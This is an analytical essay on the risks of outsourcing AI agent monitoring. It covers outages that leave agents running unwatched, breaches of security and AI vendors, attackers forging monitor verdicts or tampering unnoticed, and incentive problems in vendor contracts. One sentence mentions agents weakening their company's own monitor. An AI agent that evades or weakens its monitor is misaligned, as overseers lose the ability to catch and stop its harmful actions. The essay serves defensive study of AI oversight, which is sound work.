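Model providers have outages. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude models* (2026) records one in February. IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Code and Claude Cowork* (2026) repeats Anthropic's notice of another in August, which Anthropic blamed on a cloud provider. Anthropic's status page (2026) lists three incidents between 8 and 16 November that affected both Claude Code and the Claude API, which other companies' software uses to access the models.

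| Date in 2026 | Duration | Affected services |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February | 35 minutes | Claude API and Claude Code |
| 28 August | about 3 hours | Claude Code and Claude Cowork |
| 8 November | 14 minutes | Claude API and Claude Code |
| 13 November | about 2.5 hours | Claude API and Claude Code |
| 16 November | 73 minutes | Claude API and Claude Code |

The three November incidents lasted about four hours in total, while 99.9% availability allows 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. Many requests probably succeeded during that time, since Anthropic reported errors and degraded performance rather than a complete outage. Faults at other companies can also disrupt Anthropic's products. On 12 and 13 November, a fault at Microsoft caused Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector to return errors for many requests over more than 24 hours.

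Monitors that call Claude presumably had trouble in some of these incidents, but there appears to be no public report of that, or of any other outage in which a hosted agent monitor failed its customers. The lack of reports is weak evidence that such outages are rare, because the market is young, vendors may not publish short failures, and a customer whose monitor fails open may never notice the outage.

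A model outage can leave agents unwatched, depending partly on which models the agents use. If Claude powers both the agent and the monitor, an outage at Anthropic will often stop both, and a stopped agent can't do anything harmful. An agent that runs on an OpenAI model can keep acting while its Claude-based monitor is down. Using the same supplier for both is therefore safer in this respect, although two models from the same company may share blind spots. It doesn't guarantee that the agent and monitor will stop together, because one model can fail while others keep working. On 10 November, for example, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were overloaded for four minutes.

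### A backup monitor

Concentration is most worrying when customers can't easily switch providers. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) cites a finding by European banking supervisors that 82% of the critical functions banks outsource to external companies are difficult or impossible to move to another supplier.

Switching to a second monitor should be easier than replacing most other services, because a request for a verdict changes nothing outside the monitor. If the first monitor fails, the enforcement point can safely send the same request to a backup. Repeating an agent's actions, however, can do harm. Waghmare and Sufi simulated suppliers that carried out a transaction and then failed to confirm it. When the software retried with a second supplier, the transaction happened twice in every case. They used scripted requests and no real agents, but the problem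 is the same for an agent that pays an invoice, gets no confirmation and tries another payment service.

A backup vendor is useful only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. Two vendors that run in the same cloud, or call the same AI model, may fail together. The customer would also have to keep its rules current in both products and let a second company see its agents' work. For many customers, a local copy of the fixed rules will be a cheaper fallback, though it can't judge difficult cases.

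### Agents that keep working unwatched

When a website goes down, its users notice within minutes. They lose sales and time, but most of the damage stops growing when the site returns. An outage of a monitor that fails closed is similar, because the agents stop and people complain. If the monitor fails open, the agents keep working unmonitored, and nobody has an obvious reason to check on them. Restoring the monitor doesn't undo anything harmful the agents did in the meantime, such as sending customer records to a stranger.

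The closest precedent is an outage on 29 May 2025 at SentinelOne, whose software protects customers' computers from attack. According to SentinelOne (2025), a flaw in an old control system deleted the network routes that connected its cloud services. Customers could not log in to their consoles for over six hours. Analysts at managed security services that relied on SentinelOne also lost visibility. Axios' *SentinelOne says services restored after hours-long outage* (2025) describes security teams as "flying blind", unable to assess incidents or respond by hand.

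The software on customers' computers continued to block attacks because SentinelOne had designed it to work without a constant connection to the cloud. A hosted agent monitor, by contrast, runs its checks in the cloud while the agents run on the customer's side. If the connection were lost, the agents would keep running, restricted only by the rules saved at the enforcement point.

As a rough calculation, suppose a provider has 1,000 customers like the company in the earlier examples. Each customer's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, 10 of them harmful, and the monitor catches 92.9% of the harmful ones. In a three-hour outage, each customer's agents would make 12,500 unchecked calls, including about 1.2 harmful ones that the monitor would normally have blocked. Any one customer might see nothing unusual, but there would be about 1,160 extra harmful actions across all of them.

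That assumes harmful actions occur at their usual rate. Attackers could raise the rate, because they can see on a popular vendor's status page when many companies may have no protection. Customers need the same notice, so the vendor cannot reasonably keep the outage secret, but it can at least warn them directly and quickly. SentinelOne posted a notice in its customer portal 73 minutes after the failure began, but did not email all its customers until almost five hours after it began.

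If the monitor is giving wrong verdicts, customers may get no notice. A customer can watch for this by counting blocks. If the monitor normally blocks 1 action in 2,000, a company with 100,000 actions a day should see about two blocks an hour, and if blocks occur at random, a three-hour gap has only about a 0.2% chance. A company with 1,000 actions a day expects one block every two days, so an afternoon without any is normal. The vendor can add up blocks across all its customers and would notice a sudden drop much sooner. Small customers can plant test actions instead of relying on block counts.

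Once the monitor is working again, the customer can have it review the actions it missed. After SentinelOne's outage, customers had lost no security data, and the company worked through the backlog by the next morning. For agents, such a review is possible only if the customer's systems kept a full record of each action and its context during the outage. The customer can't use the review to recall an email that was already sent, but can learn from it which passwords to change and whom to warn.

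## What can an attacker reach by breaching the monitoring vendor?

An attacker who breaches a monitoring vendor may be able to use whatever access the vendor has. This can do more damage than an outage, which leaves customers without a check on their agents for a few hours. A vendor may have up to four powers over a customer: reading records of what agents do, holding keys to the customer's other systems, giving verdicts on agents' actions, and changing rules or software on the customer's side. Keys are any credentials that let software log in, such as passwords or access tokens.

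The four arrangements for buying oversight grant these powers to different degrees. Contracts and settings vary, so the table gives only the usual position.

| Power | Hosted monitor | Vendor's software on the customer's systems | Monitor from the agent's supplier | Analysts and software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read agents' records | Yes | Usually no | Yes | Yes |
| Hold keys | In some designs | Usually no | Often | Usually |
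| Give verdicts | Yes | No | Yes | Through the software |
| Change rules or software | Rules, and any local program | Through updates | Yes | Usually |

A hosted monitor that only returns verdicts, as with Copilot Studio, needs no keys, but a proxy like Obsidian Security's probably holds some. Self-hosting gives the vendor the least power, because the customer's own copy of the monitor produces the verdicts and the vendor influences it mainly through updates.

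The agent's supplier often has most of these powers before it sells any monitoring. For example, Anthropic's models run Claude Code, so Anthropic already receives the conversation. Using Anthropic's monitor as well exposes little new data, but a single breach could then affect both the agent and the monitor. Analysts tend to need the most access, because they can't contain an attack without some control over the customer's systems.

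### Reading the records

The record of a coding session can expose source code and customer data. It can also help an attacker plan a second attack by showing how the company's systems fit together and which actions the monitor blocks. If the record contains a working credential, the attacker can use it to gain further access.

This happened in 2023 at Okta, whose software logs employees in to their company's other applications. When a customer reports a fault, Okta's support staff may ask for a HAR file, a recording of the traffic between a browser and a website. The file can contain a session token, which shows the website that a user has already logged in. Anyone who copies it may be able to act as that user until the token expires.

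*Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) reports that an Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and that the password for a support system account had been saved to that profile. The attacker most likely obtained the password by breaking into the employee's Google account or a personal device. Between 28 September and 17 October, the attacker had access to files from 134 customers and used stolen tokens to hijack sessions at five of them. Okta at first said the breach affected less than 1% of its customers, but Krebs on Security (2023) reports that Okta later found the attacker had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly all its support users. An outside forensic firm then reviewed the incident and, according to Okta, found no further malicious activity.

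Okta's customers noticed the problem first. The password manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, and the security company BeyondTrust did so on 2 October. Okta's investigators missed the downloads for two weeks because they searched the logs for support cases, and the attacker had opened the files from a separate tab, which produced a different kind of log entry. On 13 October, BeyondTrust gave Okta a suspicious network address, which led the investigators to the stolen account. Okta disabled the account on 17 October, 18 days after 1Password's report.

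BeyondTrust (2023) describes how it limited the damage. Within 30 minutes of an administrator uploading a HAR file, someone was using the token inside it. BeyondTrust allowed administrators to use Okta's console only from devices it managed, which blocked the attacker there. The attacker instead used Okta's programming interface, which the restriction did not cover, to create an account named like a backup service. BeyondTrust's alerts detected this, and its staff disabled the account before the attacker could use it. BeyondTrust sells this kind of detection, so its account is partly advertising, but Bradbury's timeline confirms when BeyondTrust raised the alarm. Cloudflare also detected the intrusion independently, more than 24 hours before Okta told it, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

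The affected customers could also have removed the tokens before uploading their files, as Okta recommends in the advisory quoted by Duo. The same precaution would help with a hosted monitor, which receives such material constantly, not just when something breaks. The monitor rarely needs the password itself. If the customer's software replaces each password with a label, the monitor can still detect that an agent is about to email one to a stranger. Limiting how long the vendor keeps records also helps. At a steady rate of use, a vendor that deletes records after 30 days holds about a twelfth as many for an attacker to steal as one that keeps them for a year.

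### Holding keys to other systems

An attacker with a stolen key can log in to the customer's system directly. This bypasses the agent, so the monitor has no agent action to check. The damage depends on what the key permits and how soon someone revokes it.

Managed service providers, which run other companies' IT systems, hold many such keys, and the Cloud Hopper intrusions exploited this. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* summarises an indictment made public in December 2018. The indictment alleges that from about 2014 a group called APT10 installed malicious software, disguised as ordinary system files, on providers' computers and stole administrators' credentials, which it then used to enter clients' networks. It also alleges that the group sometimes moved one client's data through another client's computers before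 taking it out.

The indictment alleges victims in at least 12 countries and describes at least 14 victim companies, including a global financial institution and a biotechnology company. The Justice Department's summary does not give the number of providers or explain how the group first got into them or how it was detected. It also describes thefts from more than 45 technology companies and government agencies, but these belong to a separate, earlier campaign. These are all allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

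Clients would have had trouble spotting such an intruder because the login details were genuine. CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack* (2021), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency after a later attack, advises clients to limit a provider's accounts to the systems it manages, disable those accounts when not in use, and route the provider's traffic through one dedicated connection. It also advises them to collect the provider's activity logs in their own monitoring system. These measures make unusual logins easier to notice and reduce the number of systems an attacker can reach with a stolen account.

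Software companies also hold credentials for their customers' systems, often OAuth tokens, which let one application access another without the user's password. Two thefts of such tokens exposed data from many companies, including security companies.

The first breach involved Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites sold by Salesloft. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* (2025), Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens connecting Drift to other applications. From 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to copy data from Drift customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep records of their clients and sales. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though fewer may have lost data.

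The warnings came late and in stages. On 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens, but did not tell them the tokens had been stolen (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google's researchers disclosed the thefts on 26 August. Two days later, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) widened the warning to every token stored in or connected to Drift. A customer that followed only the first notice would still have been exposed through its other connections.

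The second theft began on 11 June 2026 at Klue, which sells information about its customers' competitors. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) explains that an attacker used a stolen access token for GitHub, where Klue kept its code, to add a program that collected customers' OAuth tokens. Salesforce noticed suspicious activity and told Klue on 12 June, and Klue cut off the attacker that morning. CrowdStrike, which investigated for Klue, could not find out how the attacker got the GitHub token.

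Klue's response took about a day, which was too slow for many of its customers. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), from the US brokerage industry's regulator, states that more than a dozen organisations had confirmed they were affected. They included LastPass, Huntress, Recorded Future and BeyondTrust, whose alertness had protected it in the Okta case. HackerOne's *Security Advisory* reports that the attacker copied business contacts and sales records but did not reach its products. Even so, a security company's sales records can help an attacker. *“Klue” supply chain attack* (2026), a notice from Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity team, points out that they can reveal which defences other organisations use. A monitoring vendor's list of customers and their settings would be useful for the same reason.

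FINRA advises firms to look for bulk queries and unusual patterns of token use. These checks can reveal a theft but may not prevent it, since a script can copy a database quickly. Customers of Drift and Klue could have reduced the loss by allowing each token to read only the fields the product needed.

Braintrust is a closer precedent for agent monitoring, because it records and evaluates how its customers' AI systems perform. In May 2026, hackers got into one of its Amazon cloud accounts and probably obtained the keys its customers use to access AI models. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that Braintrust discovered the breach on 4 May, after someone reported suspicious behaviour, and emailed customers the next day. It asked all of them to replace the keys.

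In a notice quoted in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026), Braintrust confirmed that the incident had affected one customer. Three more had reported suspicious jumps in their use of AI models, which Braintrust was still investigating. Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that Braintrust probably also stored keys for Box, Dropbox, Stripe and other large companies. Those companies may have been exposed, but his comment doesn't show that anyone misused their keys.

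A thief with a model key can run up bills in the customer's name. If a monitor uses the same key, the thief could also use up the customer's allowance, and the monitor's requests would fail. No one reported this happening at Braintrust. A customer can guard against it by giving the monitor a separate key with its own spending limit.

### Changing rules or software

The power to change software on the customer's machines can be the most dangerous, because it can include the other three. A malicious update runs with whatever permissions the monitor's local program has, so it may be able to read records, steal keys and stop the monitor from blocking anything. Changing a rule does less but is harder to notice. For instance, an attacker could add one outside address to the list of approved email recipients.

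The July 2021 attack through Kaseya shows that attackers can use a vendor's product to reach its customers' clients. Kaseya makes VSA, a program that service providers use to manage their clients' computers remotely. The attackers found unknown flaws in VSA that let them skip the login and run commands. According to Kaseya's incident report, quoted by TechTarget, they then used VSA's normal functions to install ransomware on the clients' computers, so they did not need to alter Kaseya's code.

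Kaseya learned of a possible attack from internal and outside sources on the afternoon of 2 July, and shut down access to VSA within an hour. Kaseya (2021) put the number of breached customers at about 50 out of more than 35,000, and a later statement reproduced by Rapid7 (2021) put it at fewer than 60. Many were service providers, and Kaseya estimated that the ransomware spread to between 800 and 1,500 other businesses as a result, or 16 to 30 for each of the 50 breached customers. The Star (2021) reports that outside experts suspected the total was too low, because investigators were still finding victims.

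The victims included many small firms. Kaseya says its customers serve businesses such as dentists' offices and small accountants. A dentist's office could hardly have inspected the commands its IT provider sent. Its best protection would have been a recent backup that neither the provider nor the attackers could reach, and CISA recommends keeping such backups. A company that buys a monitor could keep a copy of the monitor's rules where the vendor can't edit it, and regularly compare that copy with the rules in use.

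Kaseya found no evidence that the attackers had compromised customers of its hosted version, but it took that version offline as a precaution. According to CISA, Kaseya began restoring it on 11 July, nine days later. That is about 300 times the downtime that 99.9% availability allows in 30 days. If a monitoring vendor went offline for that long, the company in the earlier examples, which failed open, would let through about 84 harmful actions that the monitor would normally block. A customer's plan for losing its monitor therefore has to work for more than a week, especially if the vendor shuts down because of a breach.

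In March 2026, a similar attack spread through tools that developers use to build AI systems. It started with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known security flaws. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes an earlier break-in at the end of February, after which the Trivy team replaced its credentials but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a companion tool, so companies that requested a version they already trusted received the attackers' code. The Trivy team contained the attack after about three hours, but on 22 March the attackers got back in and published more malicious versions.

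One of Trivy's users was LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that connects applications to AI models from different companies. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, identify three weaknesses in LiteLLM's build process. It accepted new versions of Trivy automatically, it ran every step in a shared environment, and that environment held long-lived keys for publishing releases. The malicious scanner could take those keys when it ran.

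On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI, the public library of Python software, quarantined them. The code searched for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets, then sent them to an address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. Companies that had set their systems to use a specific version, and did not upgrade that day, were safe, as were users of LiteLLM's hosted service and its official packaged version.

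The number of companies harmed is uncertain. Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, confirmed a security incident tied to the attack, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. Mercor described itself as one of thousands of affected companies. Fortune (2026) also mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed information about AI companies' secret projects.

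The security firm CloudSEK estimates that more than 2,500 organisations were potentially exposed (Willing, 2026, *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach*). CloudSEK stresses that even a strong match in its data does not prove that attackers got into an organisation or used its keys. The harm could also grow, because removing the malicious software doesn't cancel the keys it has already copied. Customers have to replace every key the software could have reached.

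The LiteLLM attack is relevant to monitoring because many monitors need to connect to models from several companies. A vendor could use a gateway like LiteLLM without its customers knowing, and a compromised release could then expose the vendor's keys and whatever those keys give access to.

### Giving verdicts

An attacker who controls the verdicts can make the monitor return "allow" or "block". A false "allow" causes harm only when an agent is already trying to do something harmful, so the attacker would also have to mislead the agent, for example with a malicious invoice.

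How much an attacker gains by making the monitor return "allow" every time depends on how good the monitor was. If it normally catches 92.9% of the attacker's actions, 7.1% get through, so the attacker would become about 14 times as likely to succeed. If it normally catches only half, the chance of success would double. Fixed rules or a sandbox on the customer's side would still stop some of the actions.

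An attacker could halt agents at every customer by sending false "block" answers. The attacker might demand money to stop, or wait for customers to turn the monitor off so they can get back to work. The agents would then run without protection, even though the attacker had never approved a harmful action.

Counts of blocked actions and planted test actions would probably reveal crude tampering, such as a monitor that allows everything, but they would not reliably catch an attacker who changed one verdict for one customer. To find that change, the customer would need its own record of actions and verdicts, because the attacker might have altered the vendor's record too. A second model could later review the risky actions in the customer's record.

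None of the attackers in these cases is known to have forged a verdict. They used the other three powers, reading support files at Okta, taking keys from several suppliers, and misusing or altering software in the Kaseya, Trivy and LiteLLM attacks. The Trivy attack came closest to producing a false verdict, though the scan itself seems to have been real. According to Aqua Security, the malicious code in the companion tool ran before the genuine scan, so users saw the results they expected while the code stole their secrets.

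This is only weak evidence that forged verdicts are unlikely. Most of these suppliers never approve or refuse a customer's actions, so there was no verdict to forge. Okta does decide who can log in, but the attacker breached its support system, not the service that makes those decisions. A forged verdict is also useful only as part of a longer attack, so it may attract ordinary criminals less than keys, which are worth money on their own. A patient attacker with one target might still find it worthwhile. Cloudflare's faulty bot scores were accidental, but they showed that wrong answers can reach many customers at once.

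### Are companies safer running their own monitors?

Attackers also breach organizations that run their own security tools. The European Commission used Trivy on its systems and received the malicious version through its normal updates. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that this was how attackers obtained a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts on 19 March. The Commission's security team received the first alerts five days later.

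The attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some email content. The data came from websites that the Commission hosts for up to 71 clients, at least 29 of them other EU bodies. A criminal group published it on 28 March. The Commission's use of someone else's software thus harmed both the Commission and the clients it supplied.

In the Kaseya and LiteLLM attacks, the known victims ran the software themselves, and users of the hosted versions were unaffected. A hosting company may apply fixes sooner and control its updates more carefully than a typical customer. But at Klue and Braintrust the hosted services were breached, so these cases do not show that either self-hosting or vendor hosting is safer in general.

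A company that writes its own monitor avoids the monitoring vendor, but it would probably still rely on free software packages and a cloud provider, and might call another company's AI model. It would also need someone to watch for warnings about all of them. An in-house monitor may also be easier for the company's own agents to weaken, as happened at OpenAI.

A shared vendor clearly increases the number of companies that one breach can affect. Suppose that each of 1,000 companies runs its own monitor and has a 3% chance of a breach in a year. About 30 would be breached in an average year. If they all use a vendor with a 1% chance, all 1,000 will be exposed together about once a century. That averages 10 companies a year, so each company is better off with the vendor, as long as a breach does equal damage in both cases.

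These percentages are invented, and the vendor's would probably not stay at 1%. One breach of the vendor gives an attacker access to 1,000 companies, so the vendor should expect more determined attackers as it grows. It can also afford better security than most of its customers, and there is no good public data on which effect is larger for agent monitoring.

The calculation also covers only the monitor. The agents and most of their keys stay with the customer, where an attacker can still target them directly. If the customer keeps its own records, which it needs to check the vendor, sending them to a hosted monitor creates a second copy to protect.

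## Does the vendor gain by watching well?

A monitoring vendor can fail its customers by watching less carefully than it promised, even without an outage or breach. It might pass fewer doubtful actions to its expensive model, put off work on new kinds of attack, or schedule too few analysts at night. Each of these saves money and would be hard for a customer to notice.

A client can learn little about a vendor's effort from its results. Suppose a company's agents attempt one seriously harmful action a year on average, at random times. No such action would get through in 99.4% of months with a monitor that catches 92.9% of them, and in 95.9% of months with a monitor that catches only half. A month with no known misses therefore hardly distinguishes the two monitors, and in some of those months a harmful action will have got through that nobody has discovered yet.

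Economists call this problem moral hazard. It arises when one party can take less care than it should because someone else bears the cost and cannot observe the effort. *A Game Theoretic Economics Framework to understanding the Information Security outsourcing Market* (Ding and Yurcik, 2005) applies the idea to managed security providers. It notes that a well-protected system may fall to an intense attack while a neglected one does fine for a long time. Skilled hackers may even prefer the hardest systems to break into.

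Part of the difficulty of checking a vendor's work arises with any hired expert. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that people hire specialists for knowledge they lack, and so can never completely check the specialists' work.

In Ding and Yurcik's model, a buyer and a provider work together over many periods, and the provider's effort makes good results more likely but doesn't guarantee them. The best contract pays the provider more after good results. If the buyer could see the provider's effort, a fixed price would be enough. It is hard to choose which results to reward when the provider monitors AI agents, because a month without losses is weak evidence of good monitoring. A score on the customer's own test cases would be a better basis for payment.

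### What a customer's loss costs the vendor

Suppose better checking for one customer would cost the vendor $60,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $5 million loss from 4% to 1%. The reduction is worth $150,000 a year to the customer (3% of $5 million), so the two companies together would gain $90,000 a year. But the vendor decides by comparing the $60,000 with its own expected saving. If its contract caps its liability at $200,000, that saving is $6,000 a year (3% of $200,000).

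| Vendor owes after a loss | Vendor's expected saving per year | Saving minus the $60,000 cost |
|---|---|---|
| One day's fee, about $280 | $8 | −$59,992 |
| $200,000 | $6,000 | −$54,000 |
| $2 million | $60,000 | $0 |
| $5 million | $150,000 | +$90,000 |

The vendor would have to owe at least $2 million before better checking paid for itself. Raising its fee by $60,000 alone wouldn't solve this, because the vendor could take the money and skip the work.

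The first row assumes a customer that pays about $100,000 a year and is close to what some providers have offered. Hui, Ke and colleagues (2019) surveyed the remedies in managed security contracts in *Bilateral Liability-Based Contracts in Information Security Outsourcing*. Trustwave offered one day's charge, CenturyLink two days' and Dell SecureWorks a thirtieth of the monthly charge, while IBM's premium service paid up to $50,000 a month. These contracts are several years old and none covers AI agents, but Compliance Week's *Cybersecurity terms in third party contracts* describes caps tied to recent fees as routine in this business.

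The vendor has a much stronger incentive to make improvements that it can share among customers. If it spends the $60,000 once on better instructions for its model, and this protects 100 customers equally well, its expected saving is $600,000 even with the $200,000 cap. Moral hazard is therefore a bigger concern for work that the vendor must pay for separately for each customer, such as running a stronger model on every doubtful action or having an analyst read the alerts.

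A failure can also damage the vendor's reputation and drive customers away. With the $200,000 cap, better checking pays off only if the vendor expects each failure to cost it another $1.8 million in lost business. If each customer is worth $50,000 in future profit, that means losing 36 customers per failure. A vendor with 1,000 customers could easily lose that many after a public disaster. But if only one failure in four became known, each known failure would have to drive away 144 customers.

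Customers can make renewal a stronger incentive by basing it on tests instead of waiting for a disaster. If a renewal is worth $200,000 to the vendor, better checking pays when it raises the chance of renewal by at least 27 percentage points, because 27% of $200,000 covers the missing $54,000. Good tests might well make that much difference, as long as the customer is prepared to leave.

Ding, Yurcik and Yin (2005) modelled moral hazard and reputation together in *Outsourcing Internet Security*. In their model, the stronger the effect of reputation, the less a provider's pay needs to depend on performance. But if serving many customers makes the service much better, as is probably the case for agent monitoring, pay should depend on performance however strong the reputation effect is. One plausible reason is that customers will tolerate some slacking from a large provider if the smaller ones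 are worse.

### When the customer can slack too

Making the vendor liable for the full $5 million would fix its incentive but could weaken the customer's, because a fully compensated customer has less reason to limit its agents' permissions or respond to alerts. The customer's actions can determine whether an attack succeeds. In 2013, the retailer Target lost more than 100 million customer records in a breach that cost it $148 million. Hui, Ke and colleagues recount that its security vendor, FireEye, had detected the attack and alerted Target, which failed to act.

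Lee, Geng and Raghunathan (2013) analyse this situation, in which neither side can see the other's effort, in *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard*. They show that the usual contract, where the vendor refunds part of the customer's loss, cannot bring both sides to the best level of effort. Each side has to face the whole loss to take the right amount of care, but a refund only divides the loss between them. If the vendor pays $2 million of the $5 million, the customer bears the other $3 million, and both have too little at stake.

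The proposed solution is for the vendor to pay its other clients. If one client lost $5 million, the vendor would pay $5 million to the others and nothing to that client. The vendor and that client would then each have the full $5 million at stake. In the model, this works whenever a vendor has at least two clients.

A monitoring vendor would have trouble selling such a contract. A company that had lost $5 million would receive nothing, while strangers profited from the loss. The company would also have no financial reason to report the breach, so the vendor could pay it a little to keep quiet. None of the contracts that Hui, Ke and colleagues surveyed used this arrangement.

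Hui, Ke and colleagues propose a contract that involves only the vendor and the customer. The vendor pays full compensation for a loss, but only if the customer's own effort reached an agreed threshold. For an agent monitor, the threshold could require the customer to limit its agents' permissions and send the monitor every tool call with its inputs. The customer meets the threshold because it would otherwise bear the loss alone. The vendor expects this, so it also faces the full loss and has reason to spend the $60,000.

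This requires someone to check, after a breach, what the customer did. Agent monitoring may be well suited to this because the records show which actions reached the monitor and what permissions the agent had. Many existing contracts already set conditions of this kind, such as accurate contact details or an approved configuration, but they don't provide the full compensation. Hui, Ke and colleagues find that any cap below the full loss makes all these contracts inefficient, although theirs still does better than payments to other clients. Even without a contractual cap, a young company can't pay out more than it has.

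### Asking a vendor to find its own mistakes

Watcher blocks actions and reviews sessions afterward. Buying the two together is convenient, but when the review finds a harmful action that the monitor allowed, it also reveals the vendor's own failure.

Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2014), in *Outsourcing Information Security*, study this conflict in managed security. They assume that neither the provider nor the client can be sure whether a breach has happened unless someone tries to detect it. If one provider handles both prevention and detection, it has a strong incentive to neglect detection. In the earlier example, a vendor that searched thoroughly for missed harm would pay for the search and then owe $200,000 if the search succeeded.

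Giving detection to a second provider reduces this problem but creates others. The two providers' interests can diverge from the client's, and the client loses the benefits of having one provider do both jobs. For example, a vendor that reviews the sessions it has monitored can use each miss to improve its blocking rules, while a separate reviewer would have to report the miss to a competitor. Splitting the work can be worse than leaving it with one provider. The paper proposes a third contract that outperforms both arrangements in several respects.

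A customer doesn't always need two vendors. The conflict of interest is strongest when a vendor would lose money or a renewal by finding a problem it missed. A vendor that owes almost nothing for a missed problem has little financial reason to hide it, but also little reason to avoid missing it.

Hui, Hui and Yue (2012), in *Information Security Outsourcing with System Interdependency and Mandatory Security Requirement*, model clients whose security is linked through a shared provider, so that trouble at one can spread to others. A mandatory security requirement, such as a law or industry standard, makes the provider work harder, but it also leads the provider to take on more clients, all of whom then share the risk. If the requirement is too strict, society ends up worse off, and making compliance verifiable can increase the loss. They therefore doubt that certifying or auditing providers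 is always wise. Similarly, a rule requiring companies to have a monitor for their AI agents might push them toward the same few vendors.

All of these results come from theoretical models, which can show that an incentive exists under stated assumptions but not how many providers act on it.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how people who check others respond to incentives comes from pollution audits in India. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom they choose and pay. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Over two years, they studied 473 factories and randomly assigned about half to the new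 arrangement.

Under those rules, the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements. Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned more.

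The old system had largely broken down. In the comparison group, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, they reported only 7% of factories above the limit, while repeat checks found 59% above it. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the estimated cost of taking the readings, so some auditors were probably inventing their figures. Auditors filed false reports even though the regulator could strike them off for it and a factory could not keep the same firm for more than three years in a row.

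The new rules cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some firms audited factories in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from more honest firms joining the scheme. The factories also polluted less, especially the dirtiest ones, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive accurate figures.

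Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also warn that the results may not apply in other industries or countries.

The experiment differs from agent monitoring most in what the buyer wants. A polluting factory wanted a false pass, but a company that buys a monitor to protect its own data wants to know about danger. The experiment is more relevant when the buyer mainly wants to satisfy somebody else. For example, a company might need a monitor to please a regulator or insurer and choose the one that causes the least trouble. Inside a company, the team that runs the agents might choose the monitor while facing a deadline.

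In those cases, the security or audit department could choose the vendor and pay it from its own budget. Unannounced test actions would serve as the repeat checks. The accuracy bonus is also worth copying, because it rewarded agreement with the repeat readings, whether high or low. The vendor could earn a bonus for correct verdicts on a mixture of harmful and harmless test cases, which, unlike a bonus for each action blocked, would not encourage it to block harmless ones.

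### Selling both the agent and the monitor

Microsoft sells both Copilot Studio and the Defender monitor that checks the agents built with it. Microsoft earns more when customers use more agents, and frequent blocks could make those agents seem unreliable. But a serious theft through Copilot Studio would also hurt Microsoft, and Microsoft can charge for the protection.

Microsoft explains that it supplies both the agents and their monitor because of the access this provides. Defender sees each planned action in context, and customers don't have to change how the agent works. Microsoft's stated aim is to give companies the confidence to deploy agents at scale. That is a legitimate reason to sell a monitor, but it also means the monitor helps Microsoft sell agents.

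Microsoft's researchers have published ways to attack Copilot Studio agents, such as hidden instructions in a shared document and questions that make a public chatbot reveal what it can do. A company that wanted to hide its platform's weaknesses probably wouldn't publish these. But Defender stops the attack in every example, so the examples also advertise Defender and don't show how often it fails.

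Copilot Studio customers can connect another company's monitor, which is the best reply to concerns about Microsoft's conflict of interest. That competition gives Microsoft a reason to keep Defender good, provided customers can compare the products and Microsoft doesn't give its own monitor better information. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar conflicts because each includes its own monitor with its coding agents.

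### Apollo Research as evaluator and competitor

Apollo Research evaluates AI companies' models and has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors. It also sells a competing monitor, Watcher. Its *AI Agent Monitoring* page presents the tests and the product as parts of the same research effort. In *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering*, the company announced that it would test more AI companies' monitors while continuing to improve its own.

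These roles give Apollo opposing incentives. The AI companies pay it for evaluations, so it has a reason to be lenient in order to be hired again. It also competes with them, so it could gain by making their monitors look bad or by using what it learns about those monitors to improve Watcher. These incentives don't cancel out, because Apollo could be lenient about a company's model and still be harsh about its monitor.

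According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research charges the companies it evaluates a fair market price but refuses work whose payment depends on the outcome. It also turns down other grants and investments from these companies, and excludes staff from evaluating any company in which they have a financial interest. Apollo argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, and that this arrangement is adequate until the field develops better ones.

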